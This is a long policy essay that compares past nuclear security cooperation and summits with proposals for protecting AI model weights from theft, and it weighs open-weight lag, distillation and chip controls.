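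The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2020) gave Russia 57 out of 100 in its index of nuclear security conditions. Russia scored 100 for having an independent regulator, 50 for security culture and 0 for corruption, where a lower score means more corruption. These scores describe the country's rules and circumstances, so they can't show whether a particular camera still works. All this evidence predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

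It is hard to know how much of the improvement American money bought. Russia's economy recovered during the same years, and nuclear workers began to receive reasonable wages on time, which weakened one motive for theft. Luch went from poor security to being a model site, and Bunn and Kovchegin give most of the credit to managers who made security a priority. In her account of the period, *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Laura Holgate, who worked on the programmes in two US departments, credits people in the former Soviet states as well as skilful diplomacy. The programme probably sped up an improvement that also depended on Russia's own money and staff.

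### Who would pay whom to protect weights

The nuclear programme had a donor with money, recipients who lacked it, and enough shared fear of thieves to get work started. The table compares this with three hypothetical arrangements for model weights, which are not anyone's published proposals:

| Recipient | Does it lack money? | Does it fear the same thieves as the donor? | What else might the donor lose by helping? |
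| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet successor states in the 1990s | Yes | Mostly | Little |
| An ally that hosts American weights | Often not | Yes | Little |
| China | No | Only criminals and terrorists | Access for its own spies |
| A small AI developer | Yes | Yes | A commercial advantage |

In each case the work could follow the same sequence the Energy Department used. In the first months, engineers would delete stray copies of the weights, reduce the number of employees with access to the rest, and require two approvals for each transfer. Isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data would come later.

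#### An ally that hosts American weights

In 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. ThePrint reported that the deal involved a security agreement with the US and UAE governments. A host like this can afford its own fences and alarms. It is more likely to need intelligence about attackers, trained staff and realistic test attacks, so the US government would contribute expertise rather than money.

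The problems the United States had in Russia would be easier to solve with model weights. The American company can insist on access before it sends the model, and can withhold the key if the host neglects its defences, whereas the United States could not remove Russia's plutonium when it lost access to the sites. Liability would still need a written agreement, which should establish who pays if, for example, American testers accidentally shut down a data centre that local hospitals rely on.

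#### The United States and China

China's leading developers don't need American money, but the two countries share an interest in preventing the theft of each other's models. Criminals who stole a powerful hacking model from a Chinese company could use it against American hospitals, and a model stolen from an American company could do the same damage in China. This argument applies only to models whose weights the developer keeps private.

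Spying gives the United States a reason not to help China protect its model weights. In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) said that China may want to steal American weights, training methods and chips, both to strengthen its own industry and to undermine American markets and influence. American intelligence agencies presumably also want to know what Chinese laboratories can do. If American engineers helped one of those laboratories keep out the most capable states, they would also keep out their own government and show a likely attacker how Americans defend their networks.

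This conflict was much weaker in the nuclear programme. The United States had plenty of plutonium and no need to steal Russia's, and it learned more about Russian sites by visiting them. A Chinese developer would also have to trust American equipment near its weights, which seems unlikely.

Governments could reduce the conflict by sharing only defences against criminals. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups but not leading intelligence agencies, so each government could help the other's companies reach it while expecting its own best hackers to still get in. But SL3 also covers insiders, and controls that stop an employee from stealing for a gang may also stop one who works for a foreign government. Much of the advice is also already public. The most valuable help might be a warning, for example that somebody is selling a company's weights, but agencies would hold back warnings that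 revealed their sources.

The United States set a modest precedent by supporting a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, where cooperation consisted mainly of workshops and training. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose a US-China working group on open-weight models, which researchers in either country can inspect without anyone giving up secrets. The group might give officials a channel for passing on warnings, but it wouldn't protect private weights. Workshops and warnings seem achievable, but having Americans install defences inside Chinese laboratories does not, and it's doubtful that either government should want that.

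#### A rich developer and a small one

The closest match to the Soviet case would be a company with 40 employees that trains a model that can help experts design pathogens. It might have two security engineers, while a large competitor has hundreds. Both would have reason to fear a theft of the model, since the public would probably blame the whole industry for an attack that used it.

The large company's engineers might learn how the small one trains its models, so the small company could refuse to let them in, much as Russia refused access to its warhead plants. Competitors that work together may also worry about antitrust law. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) proposed an exemption for companies that give each other information or assistance in good faith, exclusively for AI security. This would remove a legal risk but would not make the small company trust the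 large one. The small company would more readily accept an outside security firm paid from a common fund.

Russia's nuclear sites pay up to 2 percent of their income into a security reserve. The agency in charge distributes the money according to requests and need, so a small site can afford an expensive upgrade. If AI developers with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1 percent into a similar fund, it would have $100 million a year. That is far too little for an SL5 site, but it could give 33 small companies $3 million each.

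Such a fund might encourage companies to neglect security until someone else paid for it. To discourage this, the fund could pay for the first upgrades in full and then a shrinking share of the upkeep, and refuse any company without a plan to pay the rest. A company that couldn't afford the upkeep could give up its model, as Kazakhstan gave up its nuclear material, by moving it to a better-protected host and deleting its own copies. Nobody could prove that the company had deleted every copy, but one that had asked for help against thieves would have little reason to keep any.

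## Using leaders' summits to raise standards

By 2009 experts largely knew how to protect nuclear material, but governments were slow to pay for the work and to approve projects that their own officials had planned. In Prague that April, US President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years and promised a summit on the subject. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

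Holgate led the American preparations. Her team invited about 50 countries, which together held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. It kept the summits outside the United Nations so that it could design its own procedures, and it counted on Obama's popularity to attract leaders who had other priorities.

### House gifts and gift baskets

Each leader appointed a senior official, called a sherpa, who could speak for the leader and get the rest of the government to keep the leader's promises. The summits were so large that the sherpas had to settle much of the substance in advance, according to *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016), whose author had worked on nuclear security in the previous US administration. If all 47 national delegations at the first summit had spoken for ten minutes each, the speeches would have lasted almost eight hours.

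Every summit ended with a communiqué, a statement that all the participants accepted, so a few objectors could weaken it. In 2016 the United States wanted the leaders to declare that they could not delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. On that point, the final text included only "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

House gifts avoided this problem. A house gift was a country's promise about its own material, laws or spending, such as giving up its highly enriched uranium, and no other country had to agree to it. American embassies asked for these promises in advance and sometimes offered technical help. At the 2012 summit, groups of willing countries also began to make joint commitments, known as gift baskets (Arms Control Association, 2015). The Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that by 2016 there were 18 gift baskets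 and nine other joint statements, and that all but three participating states had joined at least one.

The hosts also expected governments to report what they had done since the previous summit. Nobody could punish leaders for inaction, but few wanted to arrive with nothing to announce.

Tobey thinks this method suited nuclear security because countries lose little by acting first. A country that puts better locks on its uranium is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, and the locks cost little compared with the rest of a nuclear programme. Disarming or cutting carbon emissions alone, by contrast, may leave a country weaker or poorer than its rivals.

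### The pledge on insiders

At the 2016 summit the United States sponsored a gift basket on insider threats. It called for countries to run strong programmes against these threats, and for better IAEA guidance and training. The new American contribution was fairly modest. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016), the United States would add to its existing work, for example by supporting an advanced IAEA training course.

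That December the US mission in Vienna sent the pledge to the IAEA and asked it to inform all its member states. The IAEA published the pledge as an information circular, INFCIRC/908, which gave countries outside the summits a text they could join. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2017) lists 27 governments and INTERPOL as supporters. The revised *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024) lists 35 governments. The newcomers include Slovakia, Slovenia and Paraguay, none of which attended the summits. But only four of the nine nuclear-armed states have joined: the United States, Britain, France and Israel.

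Subscribers promise to support the training course and to take measures that "may include one or more" from a long list. The list includes background checks, a two-person rule, and accounting that would reveal a theft. It also includes a national policy on insiders, so a government could keep its promise by writing one. The promise has no deadline, and governments have no general duty to report what they have done.

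The subscribers have kept working together, holding symposiums in 2019 and 2024 and setting up five focus groups, according to Christian and McLaughlin (2024). A work plan by Noonan and Landers (2026), *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group*, runs to 2027. The 2024 revision added three more options, of which a country needs to choose only one: taking part in a regional meeting, using the group's materials, or presenting its own experience abroad. Fifteen of the 35 governments endorsed these additions.

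People who screen nuclear workers probably learn useful things at these meetings. But a country can host a symposium while its own plant lets one employee handle uranium alone, and the number of subscribers does not show how many plants have changed their practice.

### How much the summits caused

Fifteen countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years, according to *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026). By Tobey's count, 13 countries and Taiwan gave up their highly enriched uranium, and more than three tonnes of material went to safer storage in the United States or Russia. Protection also improved at 32 buildings, and 328 border crossings got radiation detectors.

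In their progress reports for 2016, over 40 countries described training, exercises or similar work, and over 30 reported changes to their laws, regulations or institutions, according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 highlights national progress reports* (2016). Only 15 reported physical upgrades or new security equipment. One would expect this when governments choose their own promises, since a training course is cheaper and less disruptive than rebuilding a storage site.

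Even the number of promises is uncertain. Tobey counts nearly 300 national commitments but admits that new ones are sometimes hard to distinguish from work already under way. Holgate's figure is 935, which includes institutional achievements.

Much of the work had started before the summits. By the end of 2008, American programmes had helped convert 52 research reactors in 30 countries to uranium fuel that is useless for bombs, and had moved nearly two tonnes of material to secure storage. Tobey argues that the summits sped up projects that were waiting for final approval, because leaders wanted something to announce. This is plausible, and it means the summits deserve credit for the timing of many removals but not for the idea or most of the preparation.

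Ratification of the Amendment is better evidence of the summits' influence. Holgate writes that ratifications quadrupled after 2009, which allowed the Amendment to enter into force in 2016. If 102 states had ratified by then, about 25 had done so before the summits began. That is roughly 6 ratifications a year before the summits, 12 a year during them, and 4 a year from then until July 2025. The later slowdown is partly because fewer states were left to ratify, but that doesn't explain why the rate doubled during the summits.

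Other evidence casts doubt on whether the summits raised standards. Countries converted 18 research reactors in the five years before 2009 and only 9 in the next five, although some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert. Belgium took part in the summits from the start but decided to put armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015.

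The summits also did little about the largest stocks. Three tonnes is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 1,870 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium that Tobey says existed in 2016, 83 percent of which was in military hands. The first communiqué mentioned material in weapons, but NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* says that several countries refused in 2016 to sign even a modest statement about the security of their military material. NTI's *Fostering Nuclear Security Leadership and Innovation* (2023) describes how a proposed gift basket on plutonium also failed. Still, tonnage understates what the summits achieved, because once a country has no bomb material, none can be stolen there.

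### After the leaders went home

Only two more countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016, according to Neakrase. The end of the summits is one possible reason, but the countries that could do so most easily had already done it. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Holgate (2025) writes that the remaining holders of civilian highly enriched uranium seem unwilling or unable to give it up.

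The participants had tried to prepare for the end of the summits. In 2016, 40 countries formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials who would meet every year and check that governments were keeping their promises. The officials could also recommend another summit, according to the group's founding statement in govinfo (2016), a US government archive. The group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic.

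Leaders also hoped ministers would continue the work at the IAEA's nuclear security conferences. In 2024, for the first time, ministers could not agree on a declaration, although more than 70 countries later supported a statement by the conference's two presidents. Most of the 11 IAEA circulars from the summits are inactive. Neakrase names three that still produce results, on insider threats, transport and highly enriched uranium, each organised by one or two governments.

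At an industry summit in 2016, nuclear firms also pledged to protect all their material at least to IAEA standards and to improve their cybersecurity. Holgate writes that these pledges "appear forgotten". This is a bad sign for AI, where companies would have to make most of the important pledges.

### The guest list and Russia's withdrawal

The choice of which countries to invite caused trouble that outlasted the summits. According to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the organisers first wanted around 20 countries so that leaders could have a real discussion. They ended up with 47, which was too many for that but still left out countries that wanted to come, such as Bulgaria. Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Romania and Gabon got invitations only to the second summit.

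Many of the excluded countries were developing countries, and some felt that rich countries were imposing nuclear security on them. At an IAEA conference in December 2016, countries that had missed the summits refused to build on the summits' conclusions, and the ministers' statement was weak. The organisers could probably have avoided some of this resentment by inviting more countries. This would have done little harm to the most useful part of the summits, the house gifts and gift baskets, because those don't need everyone's consent.

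Russia, the largest holder of nuclear material, told the United States in November 2014 that it would not attend the 2016 summit. It complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered with international organisations, and said the summits had exhausted their agenda. Tobey thinks the sanctions over Ukraine and Obama's poor relationship with Vladimir Putin also contributed. Obama's popularity had drawn leaders to the 2010 summit, but it also tied the summits to him and his disputes with other leaders.

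CSIS recommends sharing leadership more widely. It cites the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led together and in which Russia was still taking part in 2018. The example is weaker now because the two countries could no longer lead the initiative jointly and it has been suspended. Shared leadership may keep a rival interested for longer, but it also makes the work more likely to stop if the rival leaves.

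### AI summits and the Seoul commitments

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Weight security has been a small part of their agendas. In Paris, 58 countries including China signed a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

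The most relevant promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect the weights of models they had not released. They also agreed to publish, before the Paris summit, frameworks for managing severe risks.

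*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society group's tracker, published after the deadline. Six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. That is a poor result, given that companies could meet the only commitment with a deadline by publishing a document. The tracker is also of little use for judging the risk of theft, because outsiders can check whether a framework exists but not how well a company guards its weights.

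OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to invest in security and may well have spent heavily since then, but the promise set no level of security that they had to reach. A company could keep it by hiring one more security engineer, so it is almost impossible to break.

### The Paris Call and the UN's one-year target

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration remained open for new signatures, and the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but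 omits one company, Sakana AI.

The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating models and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration has no deadlines and doesn't mention weight theft. A theft might count as one of the "serious cyber and AI control incidents" that the signatories want to share information about, but so far they only "recognize the value" of better reporting.

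*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. For weight security, the absence of the two governments is the bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to protect their own systems, but they also need help that only the US government can give.

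Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The nuclear record suggests that a year is long enough to secure national commitments, but not to bring a binding agreement into force. Obama's first summit took place about a year after the Prague speech and produced more than 70 national commitments. The Amendment, which was binding, took more than a decade to enter into force.

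### Pledges that others could check

A summit on weight security should ask for things that somebody outside the government or company can confirm. These are hypothetical examples:

| Pledge | How others could check it | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government passes a law that requires developers to report any theft of frontier weights within three days | Read the law | Thefts that the developer never notices |
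| A government lets developers use its background checks | Read the law and count the people screened | A spy who passes the check |
| A developer lets an outside team attack its defences every year | The team confirms the date and the class of attacker it imitated | Weaknesses that the team did not find |
| A developer caps outgoing data at each site that holds weights | An auditor times the transfer of a harmless test file | Removable drives and undeclared connections |
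| A government names an office that receives warnings at any hour | Send a test warning at night | Warnings that other governments keep back to protect their sources |

These pledges are harder to meet without deliberate effort than a promise to invest in security, but none is as easy to check as the best house gifts. When a country gave up its uranium, the receiving plant could weigh it. A company that promises to delete old copies of a model cannot offer comparable proof.

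The pledges also differ in how much they would disadvantage a company that acted first. A law on reporting would apply to all developers in a country, and a warning office would not slow anyone's research. A tight data cap might slow research, so Tobey's argument about nuclear locks does not fully apply here. Competing developers could agree that their caps take effect on the same day, once all of them have signed. This would remove the fear of falling behind the other signatories, but one company that refused could delay the rest, and the group would still have to worry about competitors outside it.

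#### Who would have to come

The nuclear summits needed dozens of countries because the material was so widely spread. The most capable closed models belong to a few companies, so a useful summit could be much smaller. The United States and the other countries that host copies of these models would have to attend, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the cloud companies that run their models. China should attend too, because its companies also keep some models private.

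China is also likely to try to steal model weights, whereas theft by guests was not a serious concern at the nuclear summits. But the pledges in the table are about laws, dates and test results, so an intelligence service would learn little from them. The details of a company's defences should go only to its auditors and testers. The United States might still refuse to attend with China, or China might leave after a quarrel, as Russia did. Gift baskets would let the others continue, but the pledges would then not cover some private Chinese models.

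To avoid another dispute over invitations, the organisers could publish a rule that gives a seat to any country with a covered model on its territory and lets any other country join the pledges from the first day.

Someone would also need to follow up on each pledge. Governments could publish progress reports on their own promises and those of the companies they regulate, attach an outside auditor's findings, and set the date of the next meeting before the first one ends. A leader who would have to report in eighteen months that the country's largest developer had failed its test attack has a reason to press the company to improve its security before then.

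## When the capability can be had without theft

A developer could withstand every test attack, and criminals could still get an equally good model by downloading one that another company trained independently. Nuclear operators rarely face this problem, because terrorists almost certainly can't make their own plutonium, and states find it hard to do so secretly. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that bomb materials leave measurable traces, so routine inspections can expose secret work.

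Guarding weights, by contrast, blocks only one of several ways to get a capability, so its value depends on how much of that capability a would-be thief can get in other ways.

### Training a comparable model

A rival with enough chips, data and engineers can train its own model, and this becomes much cheaper once another company has done so first. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels this estimate speculative. It puts Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, at about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times fewer. The two models scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Even if the figure for Grok 4 is several times too high, Moonshot reached the same level half a year later with far less computation. By contrast, a country that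 makes plutonium today still has to irradiate tonnes of uranium, as the Manhattan Project did.

Several companies also have frontier models. If three of them have equally capable models, a thief needs to steal from only the one with the worst security.

### Downloading one

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared public models using a single index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

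Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for general ability since January 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

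The estimated gap also depends on the test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so a low estimate like Raschka's may understate how far open-weight models lag.

### The months that one secured model buys

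Suppose a company prevents a theft. The thief loses the use of the model from that day until somebody publishes an equally good one:

Months bought = months from the theft to the model's release + months from its release to an equal open-weight model

If the theft would have happened after the release, the first term is negative. For Claude Fable 5.1, the second term is already known. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. (The current lag is 93 days because another 29 days have passed without a better open-weight model.) Good security on Fable 5.1's release day therefore delayed access to comparable weights by about two months.

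The table shows the same calculation for a hypothetical model that a company finishes training two months before release. For each average lag, the calculation assumes that open-weight developers always take exactly that long to catch up.

| Measure of ability | Lag after release | Theft when training ends | Theft on release day | Theft two months after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, as for Fable 5.1 | 2.1 months | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
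| General, Epoch AI's average | 4 months | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cyber, middle of Epoch AI's range | 6.5 months | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Private tests, middle of the range | 9 months | 11 | 9 | 7 |

So a company gains most by protecting a model before release, when its customers don't yet need access to it. The short gaps also make slow leaks less worrying. If a data cap makes a hidden theft take six months, an open-weight model of equal general ability would be released before the theft finished or at about the same time, even if the thief started on the day training ended.

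A programme that may cost billions gives a developer only a few months of protection per model, but the same buildings and staff can protect the next model as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that resets with every release. A developer can keep thieves a few months behind for as long as its lead lasts, but only if it keeps securing each new model.

### An overtaken model can still be dangerous

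Nuclear operators can't wait for plutonium to become obsolete. After a thousand years, 97 percent of a stock of plutonium-239 will remain, and a bomb made from it will be as destructive as one made today. Somebody has to guard it until a reactor consumes it or engineers make it inaccessible.

Guarding a model stops being useful much sooner, but the model can still do harm. A program that can break into a hospital's network in December can still do so the following June if the hospital hasn't fixed its software. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It completed AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would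 be harder to attack.

A hospital is in danger whether the attacker stole the model or downloaded it. Once an equally capable model is public, securing the private one no longer reduces that danger, and only better defences will. AISI therefore describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. If they don't use those months, preventing the theft only delays the attack.

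An average score is also a poor guide to when a company can reduce security for a private model. An open-weight model may equal the private one at mathematics and ordinary programming and still be much worse at designing a pathogen. The company should first compare the two models on the particular abilities that made the private one dangerous.

### Copying the answers

A rival can learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, engineers write prompts that exercise a skill they want, such as debugging software, and collect the model's answers. They discard the bad answers and train their own model to produce text similar to the rest. Answers that include the reasoning behind them are especially useful.

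At four characters per token, 5 billion tokens of a model's answers take up about 20 gigabytes, or 1 percent of the size of a 2-terabyte model. They would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second cap in less than five hours. Protecting the weights does not prevent this, because the developer sends the answers out deliberately to the customers who buy them.

Distillation is also a normal technique. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that outside researchers use the method. The dispute is about companies that break the seller's rules to collect a model's answers. In April 2026 the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of doing this on an industrial scale, using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns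 to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge in a joint advisory on distillation and named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse these firms of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory describes a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions, and software that switches to another route when a company blocks the first. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

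Some details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September, long after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot could have downloaded them.

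The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these firms' work, which seems too strong in at least one case. They accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was released in early June 2026, according to Raschka's figures, and Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI. Moonshot would have had about five weeks, enough to improve a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one. It could have used older American models earlier, as the agencies also allege.

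Companies can make distillation harder. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that they share evidence with each other, watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky because a researcher wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Distillation is also a weaker substitute for theft for the most dangerous capabilities. A closed service can refuse to write an attack program or to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a rival can't train on those answers. A thief with the weights could remove the refusals and use all of the model's capabilities. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. This would also fit the longer lag for cyber capabilities,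 although Chinese firms may just have put less effort into them.

### Learning how the model was made

A rival could also learn a developer's methods and train a model on its own chips. In July 2026, RAND extended its work on weights to these "algorithmic insights", which include model designs, ways of selecting data and training techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal or leak them and defines five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker that RAND uses for weights.

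The first two levels are mostly good office practice, such as showing documents only to people who need them. At the third, a company classifies its information, divides its network and runs a programme against insider threats. The fourth and fifth require isolated, shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise compartmentalisation, which means few people know the whole method. This slows research, because engineers often improve a technique by discussing it with colleagues who work on something else.

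The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, so they are closer to a planning guide than to a measured standard. The experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An important method can fit into a few sentences, and an employee may reveal it at a party without meaning any harm. A data cap would not stop such a leak, and a rival can also get the method by hiring the employee.

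Better methods reduce the resources everyone else needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. If bomb design had improved as fast, a device that needed 5 kilograms of uranium-235 one year would have needed 1.8 kilograms the next, and guards would have had to protect much smaller amounts.

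A stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, whereas stolen weights work as soon as the thief can run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would have had no model to use, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A criminal gang would therefore prefer the weights, while a government with its own AI laboratories might prefer the method. Securing weights also helps protect methods, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

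### The critics' case

Because there are so many other routes to the capability, some writers reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Kahn and Horowitz make the fullest case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their first argument is that AI has uses in almost every industry and companies profit by spreading it, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the atom's most important use in international politics is still the bomb. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can tell peaceful work from military work fairly well. But a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and nobody can separate the two uses by looking at the machine.

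Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has no ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Software is easy to copy, knowledge spreads, and a government that restricts exports gives its customers a reason to develop substitutes, so restrictions can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. Afina and Lewis argue that AI is difficult or impossible to contain because it is intangible, and that checks like those of the IAEA wouldn't work. Governments also don't control the industry. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

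Kahn and Horowitz call the strategic value of nuclear weapons binary because even a crude old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. An AI model's value instead rises gradually with its performance, as an engine's does, and an old model gives a country little advantage over rivals with newer ones. They allow that superintelligence might change this, but consider it unproven.

All three pairs of critics would rather borrow from other fields. Kahn and Horowitz favour standards bodies like the one for civil aviation, and Afina and Lewis suggest approving products in stages, as is done for medicines. Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on how they use AI, because they doubt anyone can stop its spread.

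This is a strong case against using the nuclear regime to decide which countries may have AI. It is a weaker case against preventing theft, which none of the three essays treats as a separate problem. A developer has good reason to protect a dangerous ability even if it isn't the only possible source. If a model's value rises gradually with performance, keeping a better one from criminals for six months has some value, even though they will eventually get something similar.

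The critics are more persuasive about the size of the benefit. Kahn and Horowitz argue that open-source models not far behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. A fraudster who needs convincing emails has no reason to steal Anthropic's model weights. But open-weight models are clearly worse at the hardest hacking, so a gang that wants to attack a well-defended bank would gain something by stealing a better model.

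Afina and Lewis also wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI. Since then, AISI and NIST have tested models that can carry out long attacks on simulated networks without human help. This capability is very different from a threat to human survival, but it makes stealing such models a serious matter.

### Chips as the scarce ingredient

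In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer the rare-material objection by comparing advanced AI chips to fissile material. They want governments to know where these chips are and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Klyman and Piliero concede part of the point, accepting that chips are a finite physical input and that controls on them could limit who builds the best models.

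The chip supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 percent in China. Kahn and Horowitz reply that smugglers have brought many Nvidia chips into China, and that the few dominant suppliers won't always dominate.

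How much this matters depends on what the chips are for. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory, roughly like Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Suppose also that training takes three months and that the running model stores each weight in 4 bits. Kimi K3, which Tunguz says has 2.8 trillion parameters, would then fill 1.4 terabytes.

| Job | Chips needed |
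| --- | --- |
| Train a model with Grok 4's estimated computation | About 160,000 |
| Train a model with Kimi K2.5's computation | About 1,900 |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3, with some spare memory | About 20 |

For the largest training runs, chips are a fairly good equivalent of enriched uranium. A terrorist group could not collect 160,000 of them, and even a government would struggle to do it unnoticed. But smugglers could plausibly supply 1,900, so chip controls are much less effective against a company that can match last year's models with that many, by using better methods or training on another model's outputs. Chips also keep working for years, and unlike stored uranium, those already sold become more useful with each improvement in training.

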